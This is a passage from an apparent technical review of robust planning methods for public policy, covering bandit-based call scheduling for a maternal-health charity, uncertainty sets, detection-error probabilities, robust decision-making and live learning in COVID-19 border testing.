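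One of their test problems, with three artificial types of people, shows why the ordinary approach can go wrong. These people always stop listening if nobody calls them, and a call keeps them listening with a probability known only to lie in a certain range. The table below simplifies the problem to a single week, with one listener of each type and one call to make. Regret is in percentage points.

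| Type | Chance that a call works | Midpoint | Largest regret if always called | Share of calls in the best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0–100% | 50% | 95 | 35% |
| V | 5–90% | 47.5% | 95 | 30% |
| W | 10–95% | 52.5% | 90 | 35% |

A planner that uses the midpoints calls W. If a call to W works only 10 per cent of the time and a call to U always works, its regret is 90 points. No other fixed choice has a lower maximum regret, but a lottery with the shares in the last column reduces it to 60. In this example, robustness helps only because the planner can choose at random. The planners in *Restless and Uncertain* can also randomise over policies, so some of their advantage over fixed policies may come from randomising. A charity could probably defend a lottery for phone calls more easily than a government could defend random lockdowns.

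The maternal-health test used summary statistics from ARMMAN's programme and made every interval 50 percentage points wide. The robust planner's maximum regret was around 50 per cent lower than the best alternative's. The alternatives included policies that assumed the lowest, middle or highest value of every interval. In an epidemic simulation, planners divided distancing messages and masks among regions without knowing how often people met, how easily they infected each other or how well the measures worked. The robust planner again had the lowest maximum regret.

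Like Iyengar's experiments, these comparisons favour the robust planner, because they measure the quantity that only it had optimised, over the same intervals as in training. Killian and colleagues also searched for a new worst case for each alternative policy after training, but took the robust planner's regret from the game already solved in training. A new search for the robust planner's worst case would have been a harder test, since Vinitsky and colleagues' robots did badly against new adversaries despite doing well against those they had trained with. The robust planner kept its lead when Killian's team narrowed the intervals to a half or a quarter of their original width.

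The 2021 method trains a neural network for every mother, which is impractical beyond a few hundred. Two years later, in *Robust Planning over Restless Groups*, Killian, Biswas and colleagues grouped mothers with similar listening patterns and planned for the groups. They also estimated the intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means resampling the programme's records many times to see how much the estimates vary. They proved that, under a technical condition, planning by group gives the same minimax-regret strategy as planning for each mother. In tests with ARMMAN's data, their method reduced maximum regret by up to 50 per cent.

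### What the field trials compared

ARMMAN has also tested bandit planning on real mothers. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) randomly assigned 23,003 women to three groups. The first received only automated messages, the second also received calls in rotation, and the third received calls chosen by a Whittle-index policy. The staff who made the calls didn't know which group a woman was in. Over seven weeks, the first group had 1,944 drops in engagement. The third had 32.0 per cent fewer drops than the first and 28.3 per cent fewer than the second. These figures imply that calls in rotation prevented only about 5 per cent of the drops, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right women to call.

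The policy helped in a real social programme, but it wasn't robust. It used a single set of estimated probabilities for each group of similar women, and Killian and colleagues later criticised that approach for ignoring model uncertainty.

*Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes a later trial that placed 9,000 women in three equal groups. One group received no live calls. For the second, the researchers took the conventional approach of fitting a model to predict listening and then planning with it. For the third, they used *decision-focused learning*, which fits the model so that it leads to good decisions, even if some of its predictions become less accurate. The calls lasted six weeks, and according to ARMMAN's *research monitoring evaluation model*, decision-focused learning prevented more drops than the conventional approach. Like robust planning, decision-focused learning reduces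 the harm from prediction errors, but its planner still relies on a single fitted model. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) reports that calls chosen by AI also improved mothers' health behaviour.

In 2023, Killian and colleagues wrote that they were working with ARMMAN to deploy their robust method. The charity's website lists the method as research, and the published trials don't include it. There is therefore no public evidence that ARMMAN has used a robust version to choose which mothers to call.

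A robust policy might still help, but the ordinary policy's success suggests that some errors are harmless in this setting. For example, overestimating every mother's index by the same amount doesn't change who gets a call.

### Did the tests go beyond the training?

The table compares the studies that tested robust policies in simulation or on historical data. The last column shows how much performance robust policies lose when the nominal model is right.

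| Study | Uncertain in training | Changed in testing | Compared with | Result | Cost under the nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Parts of a macroeconomic model | The same kinds of change, and others | Ordinary training | More resilient, no figure in the abstract | No figure in the abstract |
| Venugopalan and colleagues | Orders and measurements | The same, with up to 5% noise | Ordinary DDPG and TD3 | Better with more noise, but depends on the measure | About equal with little noise |
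| *Restless and Uncertain*, mothers | Effects of calls and natural changes in listening | Worst cases from the same intervals | Five other policies | Maximum regret about 50% lower | Not part of the main comparison |
| *Restless and Uncertain*, epidemic | Contacts, infection risk, effects of measures | Worst cases from the same intervals | Five other policies | Lowest maximum regret | Not part of the main comparison |
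| *Robust Planning over Restless Groups* | Listening probabilities for each group | Worst cases within the estimated intervals | Other planners | Maximum regret up to 50% lower | No figure in the abstract |

Only Agrawal and colleagues report a clear benefit under kinds of change that weren't part of training. Zhao and colleagues' robust tax planner also faced new types of taxpayer, but its advantage over the ordinary planner was mostly confined to one type. The test in the bandit studies is closer to a check that the optimisation worked, though the size of the reduction still shows how much an ordinary policy could lose if the intervals are right.

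The performance that robust training loses under the nominal model is even harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues measured a loss of 3 per cent with the original taxpayers, and Venugopalan and colleagues found little difference when noise was low. Halving the maximum regret could be worth a loss of 3 per cent in ordinary conditions but not one of 30 per cent, and a charity that sees only a comparison of maximum regret can't tell which loss to expect.

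The intervals may also miss the errors that matter most in practice. *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023) drops the Markov assumption that only a mother's current state matters. In tests on data from a maternal-health programme, its method achieved about 7 to 30 per cent more engagement than the alternatives. If listening depends on several earlier weeks, a planner that uses only whether a mother is listening now will treat women with very different histories alike. Wider intervals would make its choices more cautious for all these women but wouldn't help it distinguish between them.

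## How wide should the range of plausible models be?

In their maternal-health test, Killian and colleagues made every interval 50 percentage points wide. Another team might have chosen 20 or 80, and the width can change which policy is robust. If the chance that infections stay high under the health ministry's restrictions is between 40 and 60 per cent, the robust rule is to restrict whenever infections are high, but if the range extends to 80 per cent, the rule is never to restrict.

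### What can two years of data settle?

Suppose an analyst has to decide whether the risk of a financial crisis is 10 or 20 per cent a month, using records of 24 independent months. If k of those months had a crisis, the record is more likely under the 20 per cent model by a factor of

$$\Big(\frac{0.2}{0.1}\Big)^{k}\Big(\frac{0.8}{0.9}\Big)^{24-k}$$

The likelihood ratio of a 20 per cent risk to a 10 per cent risk is about 0.67 for three crises and 1.5 for four, so the analyst should choose 20 per cent after four or more. This rule is wrong about 21 per cent of the time if the risk is really 10 per cent and 26 per cent of the time if it is 20 per cent. The average error rate is about 24 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin flip. Reducing the average to 5 per cent would take about 11 years of monthly records.

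This average is called the *detection-error probability*. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, suggest using it to decide how much robustness is plausible. If a record as long as the real one would often fail to separate the nominal model from a worse one, a planner has reason to guard against the worse one. For a planner that penalises departures from the nominal model with a parameter θ, the procedure has four steps:

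1. Pick a value of θ and solve the robust problem, which also produces a worst-case model.
2. Simulate many records of the same length as the real one, half from each model.
3. Choose the likelier model for each record and count the mistakes.
4. Lower θ if mistakes are more common than a chosen cut-off, raise it if they are rarer, and repeat.

In *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, Hansen, Sargent and Wang used the probability of confusing two models to limit a planner's taste for robustness in a model of saving. This approach is appealing because an official can understand a one-in-ten chance of confusing two models, whereas a Kullback–Leibler limit of 0.1 means little to most people.

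Someone still has to choose the cut-off. With 24 months of data and a nominal crisis risk of 10 per cent, a cut-off of 20 per cent admits risks up to about 22 per cent. Lowering the cut-off to 10 per cent raises that limit to about 30 per cent, and lowering it to 5 per cent raises it to 37 per cent. With twenty years of data, the limit for the 10 per cent cut-off would fall to just under 16 per cent. But if crises come in clusters, the months aren't independent and the record contains less information than its length suggests.

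The method also assumes that the period in which the policy will operate will resemble the past. In the case Blanchard and Leigh studied, a range estimated from a long record before the financial crisis could have excluded the fiscal multipliers that governments were about to face.

### Confidence regions and posteriors

A more familiar approach is to include every value statistically compatible with the data. If the analyst's 24 months contain three crises, an exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the monthly risk runs from about 3 to 32 per cent.

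A Bayesian analyst updates a prior distribution with the data. If the prior treats every risk as equally likely, the central 95 per cent of the posterior runs from about 5 to 31 per cent, which is hardly narrower. If the analyst instead treats experience in other countries as equivalent to another 100 months with ten crises, the range shrinks to roughly 6 to 16 per cent. Most of that precision comes from assuming that the other countries are comparable, which the 24 months of data cannot confirm.

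For a planner with many states and actions, the region has to cover all the transition probabilities at once. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a standard formula for its width:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|p(s')-\bar p(s')\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{S\,A\,2^{S}}{\alpha}}$$

Here p̄ is the estimated distribution for one state and action, n is the number of times that pair appears in the data, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and α is the accepted chance that the region doesn't contain the true probabilities. Suppose the health ministry has data from 24 weeks in which infections were high and restrictions were in place, and infections stayed high after half of them. With α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.69, so the chance that infections stay high could be anywhere from 15 to 85 per cent. An exact interval for that probability alone would be 29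 to 71 per cent. Narrowing the formula's range to 10 points either side would take 289 such weeks.

With 100 states instead of two, the right-hand side rises to 2.5. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so the region contains every possible distribution.

Petrik and Russell argue that confidence regions are wider than they need to be. The planner needs a guarantee only for the policy it will use, but a confidence region gives one for every possible policy, whatever value each state turns out to have. They instead draw plausible models from a Bayesian posterior, solve the robust problem, check whether the guarantee holds for the resulting policy, and adjust the set of models until it does.

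They tested the sets by counting how often the guaranteed return was higher than the true one. At 95 per cent confidence, this should happen in about 5 per cent of cases. In a one-step problem, it happened in 5 per cent of cases with the tailored sets but never with confidence regions or ordinary Bayesian regions, so these were too wide. In two longer problems, one of them about controlling an animal population, it never happened even with the tailored sets. The tailored sets gave better guarantees than the others but were still too cautious.

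All these methods measure uncertainty inside one model. If the equations are wrong, more data will shrink the set around the wrong answer.

### Experts, rival models and what nobody has modelled

A team can also ask experts for a range. That helps when data are scarce or when experts know about changes the data don't yet show, such as a new virus variant. But people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and experts who read the same research can make the same mistake. Forecasters' ranges for the fiscal multiplier in early 2010, for example, might well have missed the true value. Asking experts for the reasoning behind each extreme is more useful than averaging the endpoints, because the team can learn whether they disagree about a number or about how the economy works.

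Using several rival models addresses the second kind of disagreement. Hinterlang and Tänzer's eleven models differ in their equations, and varying the parameters of a single model could not reproduce those differences. The choice of models still affects the result, since their best all-round rule came out ahead because of its performance in the newer models. Modelers also tend to borrow from one another's published work, so eleven models may reflect far fewer than eleven independent judgments.

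Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, call the models a team has written down "structured" and the alternatives nobody has written down "unstructured". The planner doesn't assign prior probabilities to the unstructured ones. In the version of their approach that covers both, an adversary can reweight the structured models and also distort the probabilities inside each one. Each kind of change has its own penalty.

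In the crisis example, suppose a crisis costs 100 and the analyst gives the 10 and 20 per cent models equal weight, so the overall risk is 15 per cent. With a penalty parameter of 10 on reweighting the models, exponential tilting raises the 20 per cent model's weight to 73 per cent and the overall risk to 17.3 per cent. Reweighting can't raise the overall risk above 20 per cent, but distorting the models themselves can. With a penalty parameter of 100 on such distortions, the 10 per cent risk rises to 23 per cent and the 20 per cent risk to 40 per cent.

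Even this adversary can't introduce an event that is impossible in every model, such as a bank run in models without banks. Somebody has to think of the event and add it to the simulator. Hansen and Sargent quote a warning from the statistician George Box: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." A carefully measured interval for a transmission rate may guard against a small error while the simulator omits something that matters much more.

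### Worst cases that don't belong together

Widening the set to address all these gaps can make a planner useless. With a range of 15 to 85 per cent, the ministry would never restrict, because it would plan as though restrictions barely worked. In the example of light, moderate and strict restrictions, planning for the worst case instead leads to strict ones, which would burden people even if transmission turned out to be low.

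Rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose separately for each state and action, adds to the caution. Suppose the effect of restrictions is uncertain at ten levels of infection, and the loss at each level grows in proportion to the error, reaching 1 when restrictions work as badly as the margin of error allows. A rectangular adversary can choose the worst case at all ten levels, for a total loss of 10. If the errors must instead lie within a ball, so that their squares, as fractions of the margin, add up to at most 1, the worst total is √10, or about 3.2. "Lightning does not strike twice" sets limit how many of the probabilities can deviate. With a limit of three, the worst total is 3.

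*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* argues for ball-shaped sets of plausible models instead of rectangular ones. A circle fills 79 per cent of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25 per cent of the cube around it. Most of a high-dimensional rectangular set therefore lies near its corners, where many errors are large at once. Such combinations are very unlikely, according to the paper.

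That conclusion depends on the errors being largely unrelated. If the public has tired of restrictions, the restrictions may well work badly at all ten levels. The corner that the ball cuts off would then be one of the most likely bad outcomes, despite its small volume. A better set would use a single uncertain number for public fatigue that moves all ten effects together. It would keep that corner and exclude combinations in which restrictions fail at the fourth level but work perfectly at the fifth.

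### How much caution do the remedies remove?

Sets that link the errors are harder to compute with, but some are manageable. *Dual Formulation* gives a method for finding a fixed policy's worst case over a ball, and it clearly outperformed brute-force search. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes a different kind of set. In a three-state example, the smallest set of a common rectangular type that contains the proposed set is strictly larger. According to the paper, though, the proposed sets aren't always less conservative. These results concern computation and the size of sets, not how much better a public policy would perform.

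There is more direct evidence for applying robustness to a Bayesian prior. *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the pessimism of standard robust control to an adversary that can act again at every moment. In the paper's method, the adversary acts only once, before the run begins, by changing the probabilities of the possible parameter values within a KL limit. The policy's worst-case value then follows from the same KL formula that the curriculum method used, applied to the return of a whole run instead of the next state's value. The planner can still learn about the parameter during the run. However, the problem no longer splits into one-step Bellman equations, so the method has to optimise the policy over entire simulated runs.

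Blanchet and colleagues tested this on shares from the S&P 500 between 2015 and 2024. The table gives the average Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the return. The first prior deviates further from a sensible guess than the second.

| Method | Prior 1 | Prior 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robust control | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Bayesian, no adversary | 0.49 | 0.66 |
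| Adversary changes the prior once | 0.82 | 1.15 |

A point estimate without any prior scored 0.02. Standard robust control did worse than this and worse than holding the safe investment. Plain Bayesian averaging accounted for more than half of the improvement over standard robust control. The further gain from the one-off adversary is less certain, because each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3. As in the hedging tests of occasional redraws, the investor's trades don't affect prices, whereas a government's measures do.

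*Robust satisficing* means aiming to meet a target rather than to get the best worst-case result. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) defines it for repeated choices among uncertain options, where each individual reward, not just the average, should reach a threshold with high probability. In policy design, the term often means choosing the policy that meets a target over the widest range of models, so the team doesn't have to decide in advance how wide the range should be.

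A ministry that uses satisficing still has to choose a target return, and that choice can matter as much as the width of the range. Starting from a week of high infections, the ministry's ordinary rule returns at least −35 as long as the chance of infections staying high under restrictions is below about 64 per cent. Never restricting always returns −37.5. If the ministry insists on −35, it should restrict, because never restricting can't reach that target. If it will accept −38, never restricting is the most robust choice, because it meets the target whatever the chance of infections staying high under restrictions. Satisficing can therefore make a planner more or less cautious, depending on the target, and there seem to be no published measurements of its effect in policy design.

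### Whose worst case?

Two people can agree on which models are plausible and still disagree about which is worst. Suppose 10 per cent of a population is poor and works informally, and the government compares strict and light restrictions under two models. The virus spreads faster than expected in the first model, and informal jobs disappear faster than expected in the second. The made-up figures below are losses per person.

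| Restrictions | Model | Majority | Poor minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Faster spread | 30 | 40 | 31 |
| Strict | Faster job losses | 20 | 90 | 27 |
| Light | Faster spread | 36 | 50 | 37.4 |
| Light | Faster job losses | 30 | 50 | 32 |

For average welfare, the worst case under either policy is faster spread, and strict restrictions do better, with a loss of 31 against 37.4 under light restrictions. For the poor minority, the worst case under strict restrictions is faster job losses, which bring a loss of 90. Light restrictions do better for this group, with a worst-case loss of 50. An adversary set up to lower average welfare would keep selecting faster spread, so the planner would seldom train on faster job losses, the model that harms the minority most. Widening the set of models wouldn't fix this. The team would have to change the reward, for example by giving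 the minority's losses more weight, or run the worst-case search separately for each group.

Caution also leaves less money for other public spending. If a finance ministry sets aside the expected cost of a crisis each month, planning for a risk of 30 per cent instead of 10 triples the amount. If the risk is really 10 per cent, two-thirds of that money could have gone to clinics or schools. With only 24 months of data, moving the detection-error cut-off from 10 to 5 per cent would raise the reserve by almost another quarter. This technical change would transfer money from people who need public services now to people whom a later crisis would hurt.

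Some methods protect the status quo instead. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) judges a new policy π by its worst shortfall against the existing policy π_B over all models ξ in the set:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\xi}\ \big[\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big]$$

where ρ is the return. The paper proves that even finding the worst shortfall of one given policy is NP-hard. The criterion appeals to an official who mustn't make things worse, but it favours whatever is already in place. If the health ministry's chance lies between 40 and 80 per cent and its current rule is to restrict when infections are high, dropping restrictions could cost 10.2 points, so it keeps them. If its current rule is never to restrict, introducing restrictions could cost 5.4 points, so it doesn't introduce them. The evidence is the same in both cases, and the people whom the existing rule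 hurts bear the cost of the doubt.

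## Can testing, re-estimation or live learning replace robust training?

Robust training requires a team to decide in advance which models are plausible, often without enough data to tell. The case for the alternatives is that the health ministry doesn't have to commit so early. It can test an ordinary policy and keep it if it holds up, update the simulator as data arrive, or learn directly from the results of its own measures. If the worst case never comes, the ministry hasn't given up performance to guard against it.

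### Testing finished policies

Sensitivity analysis requires no retraining and works on any policy, including one written by hand. The simplest version changes one number at a time, which can miss dangerous combinations of errors. The ministry's table gives a 90 per cent chance that infections stay high if the country is open, and 50 per cent under restrictions. Restricting whenever infections are high still beats never restricting if only the first figure is wrong and is really 82 per cent, or if only the second is wrong and is really 65 per cent. But if the true figures are 82 and 65 per cent, never restricting is better, with a return of −33.1 against −35.3.

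Testing a policy in rival models, as was done with the interest-rate rules in eleven other economies, also catches errors in the equations. A team can use either kind of test to reject a fragile policy or choose the most robust of several finished ones, but if it trained every candidate on the nominal model, all of them may be fragile.

Even testing is expensive when the simulator is slow. Munson, Dey and Mak (2026), in *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems*, developed a method for costly agent-based models. It checks whether the *best* policy depends on an uncertain parameter, which is a different question from whether the results do. Let f(x, θ) be the average outcome of policy x when the parameter is θ. Suppose that

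$$f(x,\theta)=g_1(x)+g_2(\theta)$$

Suppose a policy's outcome is the sum of two terms, g₁(x), which depends only on the policy x, and g₂(θ), which depends only on the simulator parameter θ. Changing θ then shifts every policy's outcome by the same amount, so the best policy is the same for every θ. The test compares this additive form with one that has a third term, g₃(x, θ), in which policy and parameter interact. It fits both forms to a small number of simulations with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results of untried combinations of x and θ and estimates the uncertainty of those predictions. If the form with the interaction term fits much better, the best policy may depend on θ.

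They applied the test to Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which people gather and trade sugar and spice and die if they run out of either. In their version, sugar causes pollution, and a government can tax sugar trading, tax sugar consumption or stop harvests in polluted places. Generating data for the test took just under 11.5 hours, even for this simple model. The pollution rate and people's maximum food needs both appeared to affect the best policy, whether the goal was survival, average welfare or equality. The lowest starting wealth affected the best policy only when the goal was average welfare.

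The test can raise a false alarm, because a parameter that doubles the losses under every policy breaks the additive form without changing which policy is best. It also doesn't measure how much a government would lose by using the wrong policy. Munson and colleagues then optimised the policies with the pollution rate fixed at 20 per cent, so they found good policies for that rate but did not look for one that works across several rates.

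### Redesigning the policy after it fails

*Robust decision-making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed, mostly at the RAND Corporation, adds a redesign step to testing. Analysts look for the conditions under which a proposed plan fails, then change the plan and test it again. The method is meant for *deep uncertainty*, where the people involved don't know or can't agree on the right model or the probabilities.

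Lempert and David Groves used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. They simulated the agency's existing plan in many possible futures, each combining different assumptions about the climate, imported water and groundwater. They marked the futures in which the combined cost of water supply and shortages was too high, and an algorithm searched for a simple description of them, a step called *scenario discovery*. The plan mostly failed when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imports more than expected and less rain seeped into the ground. The analysts then tested changes that addressed these weaknesses, such as expanding groundwater storage and recycling early, and investing in efficiency later if monitoring pointed to shortages. The revised plan avoided most of the high-cost outcomes.

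The ministry could do the same. Its rule of restricting whenever infections are high fails when restrictions work badly, so an analyst might suggest that it keep this rule but stop restricting permanently if infections stay high after two restricted weeks in a row. The table shows the returns starting from a week of high infections, for different chances that infections stay high under restrictions.

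| Rule | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict when high | −27.3 | −30.0 | −33.3 | −37.5 | −42.9 | 5.4 |
| Never restrict | −37.5 | −37.5 | −37.5 | −37.5 | −37.5 | 10.2 |
| Restrict, but give up after two failures | −28.8 | −31.7 | −34.6 | −37.5 | −40.3 | 2.8 |

Regret here is the shortfall from the better of the first two rules. The new rule is never the best but always comes close. A planner who judges rules by their worst case would still choose never to restrict, since −37.5 is better than −40.3. Robust decision-making usually relies on regret or on meeting a target, and it shows officials the trade-offs instead of a strict ranking.

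*Many-objective policy search*, which water and climate planners also use, automates the redesign. The analyst writes the policy as a formula with adjustable numbers, such as one that sets how much water to release from a reservoir given its level and the season. An evolutionary algorithm tries many versions, discards any that another version beats on every goal, and makes small changes to the rest. It produces a set of policies with different trade-offs between, say, flood protection, irrigation and electricity.

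Keeping the goals separate can prevent bad surprises. In Munson and colleagues' simulation, the policy that made the survivors most equal left 1 per cent of people alive, compared with 13 per cent under the policy that maximised survival.

Such a search is robust policy optimisation in the full sense if the algorithm scores every candidate across many uncertain scenarios during the search, as it does in some projects. Its objective can then be the same as in domain randomisation or worst-case training, with only the search algorithm differing. In other projects, the algorithm searches with a baseline model and analysts test the resulting policies across the scenarios afterwards, which is sensitivity analysis with a longer list of candidates. Robust decision-making lies between the two, because people do the searching and can only try a few redesigns.

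Robust training seems to be rare in reinforcement learning for public policy, but robust policy design is an established practice elsewhere. A survey limited to reinforcement learning will miss it. That practice has mostly dealt with rivers, reservoirs and emissions, though. For taxes or lockdowns, planners would also need scenarios for how people respond, because people, unlike rivers, can change their behaviour when they expect a new rule.

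### Updating the simulator and planning again

Iannucci and colleagues built a planner that keeps revising its estimates. They tested it on COVID-19 in England, starting in August 2020 with estimates based on intensive-care data since March. For 300 days, the planner with the simpler of their two kinds of rule repeats this cycle every ten days:

1. Use the latest numbers of occupied intensive-care beds to update the probabilities of different transmission rates under each of four levels of restriction.
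2. Draw 25 sets of transmission rates from these probabilities, each with a matching estimate of current infections.
3. Simulate the next 100 days under all 25 draws for each candidate rule. A rule consists of three bed-occupancy thresholds at which restrictions tighten.
4. Use the rule with the lowest average cost for the next ten days.

With φ for the three thresholds, θₖ for a draw of the transmission rates and xₖ for the matching state of the epidemic, the planner minimises

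$$\hat C(\varphi)=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25}C(\varphi,\theta_k,x_k)$$

This is the average cost over the plausible models, not the worst-case cost. The average still encourages some caution, because any day with more than 5,000 occupied beds adds 1,000,000 points, as much as 200 days with 5,000 occupied beds. But the penalty only counts if one of the draws leads to such a day, and a scenario with a probability of 2 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the 25 draws. Averaging only the five highest-cost draws for each rule would make the planner more robust without extra simulations, though a reliable estimate would need more draws.

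In simulation, both the threshold rules and a Q-learning version greatly reduced the intensive-care burden compared with the actual restrictions. They did this roughly by restricting slightly earlier and relaxing strict measures somewhat earlier. But the test favoured the planner, because the simulated England had the same equations as the planner's own model, so re-estimation only had to find the right transmission rates. The team had also set two of the planner's fixed parameters using data up to December 2020, four months after the planner starts. The results therefore show that re-estimation can correct wrong parameter values, but not what happens when the equations are wrong.

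### Learning at the Greek border

A government could also do without a simulator and learn only from events as they happen. Iannucci and colleagues tried this with ordinary Q-learning. The algorithm could update its estimates only once every ten days, so it had 30 updates to cover 800 combinations of bed occupancy and restriction level. It reacted too late, and the intensive-care burden was higher than in reality.

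Live learning worked much better for a decision with faster feedback. In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only about 17 per cent of arriving households for COVID-19. From August to the end of October, a system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe Eva as a multi-armed bandit in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. The planners that chose which mothers to call were also bandits, but Eva kept learning from each day's results.

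Eva grouped travellers into types, mostly by country and sometimes by region. Each day it estimated how common infection was in each type, using only results from about the last two weeks. It gave most tests to the types with the highest estimated risk, but also tested types for which it had little data. Without these exploratory tests, it would soon have had no recent data on countries of moderate risk and could have missed a sudden outbreak there. Laboratories returned results within 24 to 48 hours, which Eva used to update its estimates.

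In August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies that targeted countries by their published cases, deaths or test results. In October fewer people travelled, so Greece could test a larger share of them, and Eva found only 1.36 times as many as random testing would have. The team knew how likely Eva was to test each type of traveller, so it could reweight the actual results to estimate what other policies would have found. These gains therefore don't depend on a simulator, unlike most reported gains for learned policies.

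Eva also had information that a simulator calibrated to public data could not have provided. When the researchers used published figures to predict which countries' travellers were high-risk, their models scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Adding a separate adjustment for each country raised the score only to 0.62.

But Greece used live learning for only some decisions. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, a companion paper by the same team, explains that the government had to commit to contracts with 32 laboratories before the season and couldn't safely change them in midsummer. For that decision, the team used a one-off optimisation that allowed for uncertainty in advance and, like the English planner, aimed for a good average result. Officials also kept the final say on which countries' travellers had to bring a negative test, because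 they wanted to weigh other factors.

### When nobody tries the alternative

Re-estimation can miss changes in anything a government no longer collects data on, a problem Eva's exploratory tests were designed to avoid. A ministry that has stopped imposing restrictions gets no new data on how people respond to them, so if public patience recovers, its estimate of that patience won't change, however often it updates the simulator.

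Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, show how expensive this can become. In their example, the untried action improves by D points in every period in which the planner leaves it alone. If n periods remain once it has caught up with the usual action, the loss compared with the best fixed schedule is at least

$$D\Big(\frac n2\Big)^2-\frac D4$$

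With D = 1, the loss is about 25 points after 10 periods and 100 after 20, so doubling the time roughly quadruples the loss.

Recalibration can avoid this loss if the simulator links the untried action to something the planner still observes. For instance, a ministry might infer the public's patience from how well people follow milder advice. Otherwise somebody has to try the action, which causes a loss even if nothing has changed. Let c be the smallest such loss from a single try. Parikh and colleagues prove that a planner with a false-alarm rate of α and a probability β of missing a real change must accept an expected loss of at least c(1 − α − β) when nothing has changed.

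If restrictions still leave infections high 80 per cent of the time, the ministry loses 1.5 points in each trial week. For error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the bound is then about 1.3 points, but the actual loss would be much higher because a single week provides little evidence. Determining whether infections stay high 80 or 40 per cent of the time, with roughly those error rates, takes 11 trial weeks, a loss of 16.5 points before discounting.

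Parikh and colleagues distinguish two ways of trying other actions. *Exploration* can change what happens to anyone at any time. In an *experiment*, the planner randomly assigns actions to a sample for a period set in advance, and uses the simulator to keep the expected loss within a budget. They compared the two in a simulation of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days, in which demand could shift after calibration.

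When stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the original policy by more than about 3 per cent. When mistakes were expensive and demand rose at many machines but the sales data did not show it, experiments produced a median gain of 72 per cent and recalibration alone 51 per cent, while two exploration methods gained 50 and 35 per cent. If nothing had changed, experiments lost about 2 per cent of the original policy's value, one exploration method lost 16 to 30 per cent, and the other lost 87 to 96 per cent. When demand shifted at only a few machines, recalibration alone usually did best. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to test and estimating what a test would cost, but choosing tests at random worked as well as ranking them by simulated gain.

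Public policy is harder in at least two ways. First, the theory assumes that what happens to one unit doesn't affect the others, which is reasonable for vending machines but not for neighbouring towns in an epidemic. Eleven towns could complete the ministry's 11 trial weeks in a single week, but infections crossing between them would make their results harder to compare. Second, the benefits of an experiment go largely to those outside the sample, so a town that endures a useless lockdown may reasonably object.

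### Which decisions allow which approach?

The table gives a rough judgement for several kinds of decision.

| Decision | Time until results are visible | Can the government undo a mistake? | Can it experiment? | Most suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to test at a border | 1–2 days | Mostly, the next day | Yes, at little cost to each traveller | Live learning |
| Epidemic restrictions | Weeks | It can lift them, but not reverse deaths or lost schooling | Rarely, and infections spread between groups | A robust policy at first, then re-estimation |
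| Taxes and interest rates | Months to years | Partly | Sometimes for taxes, hardly for a national interest rate | Robust design, tested in rival models |
| Reservoirs and long contracts | Often too late to help | No, or only at great expense | No | Robust search in advance |

Even an easy case like border testing raises ethical questions, because an exploratory test may go to a low-risk traveller while an infected one goes untested. Random lockdowns would need far stronger justification than random tests. Eva's designers met lawyers, epidemiologists and officials before they built the system, and they left out intrusive information such as occupations, even though it might have been useful. The Nature editorial *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021) called on scientists to help lay the legal, ethical and logistical groundwork for such systems.

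Re-estimation is less of a burden on the public, but it can't help before there are data. Iannucci and colleagues started their planner in August 2020 because in March it would have had almost no information about transmission, so its early decisions would have been unreliable. A government facing a new virus still has to choose a policy for those first months.

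## Why do so few policy-design projects use robust training?

Robust training should be most useful for decisions like those in the early months of an epidemic, when a government must act before it has the data to re-estimate anything. Yet none of the thirteen epidemic studies in Bolshov and Chumachenko's review trained for the worst case, although eleven reported some kind of sensitivity analysis. Researchers evidently know that their simulators may be wrong, so a good explanation has to show why most of them test for errors but don't train for them.

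Research teams rarely explain why they don't use robust training. Trott and colleagues, for example, list robust methods among possible improvements but give no reason for leaving them out. Most explanations are therefore inferred from what the teams did.

### How much does it cost?

Training a planner and its citizens together is already unstable, and an adversary would be a third learner that disturbs both. The training can also take a lot of computing time. Rawat reports that the AI Economist's experiments with four people who gather, trade and build took several thousand GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor). If the total was 3,000, a team with eight processors would have needed about 16 days.

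Robust training also takes more tuning. Rawat reports that off-the-shelf multi-agent methods required trying 81 to 243 combinations of settings on one standard model of household saving. A robust method has at least one more setting, such as the width of the range, and testing three values of it would triple the number of combinations.

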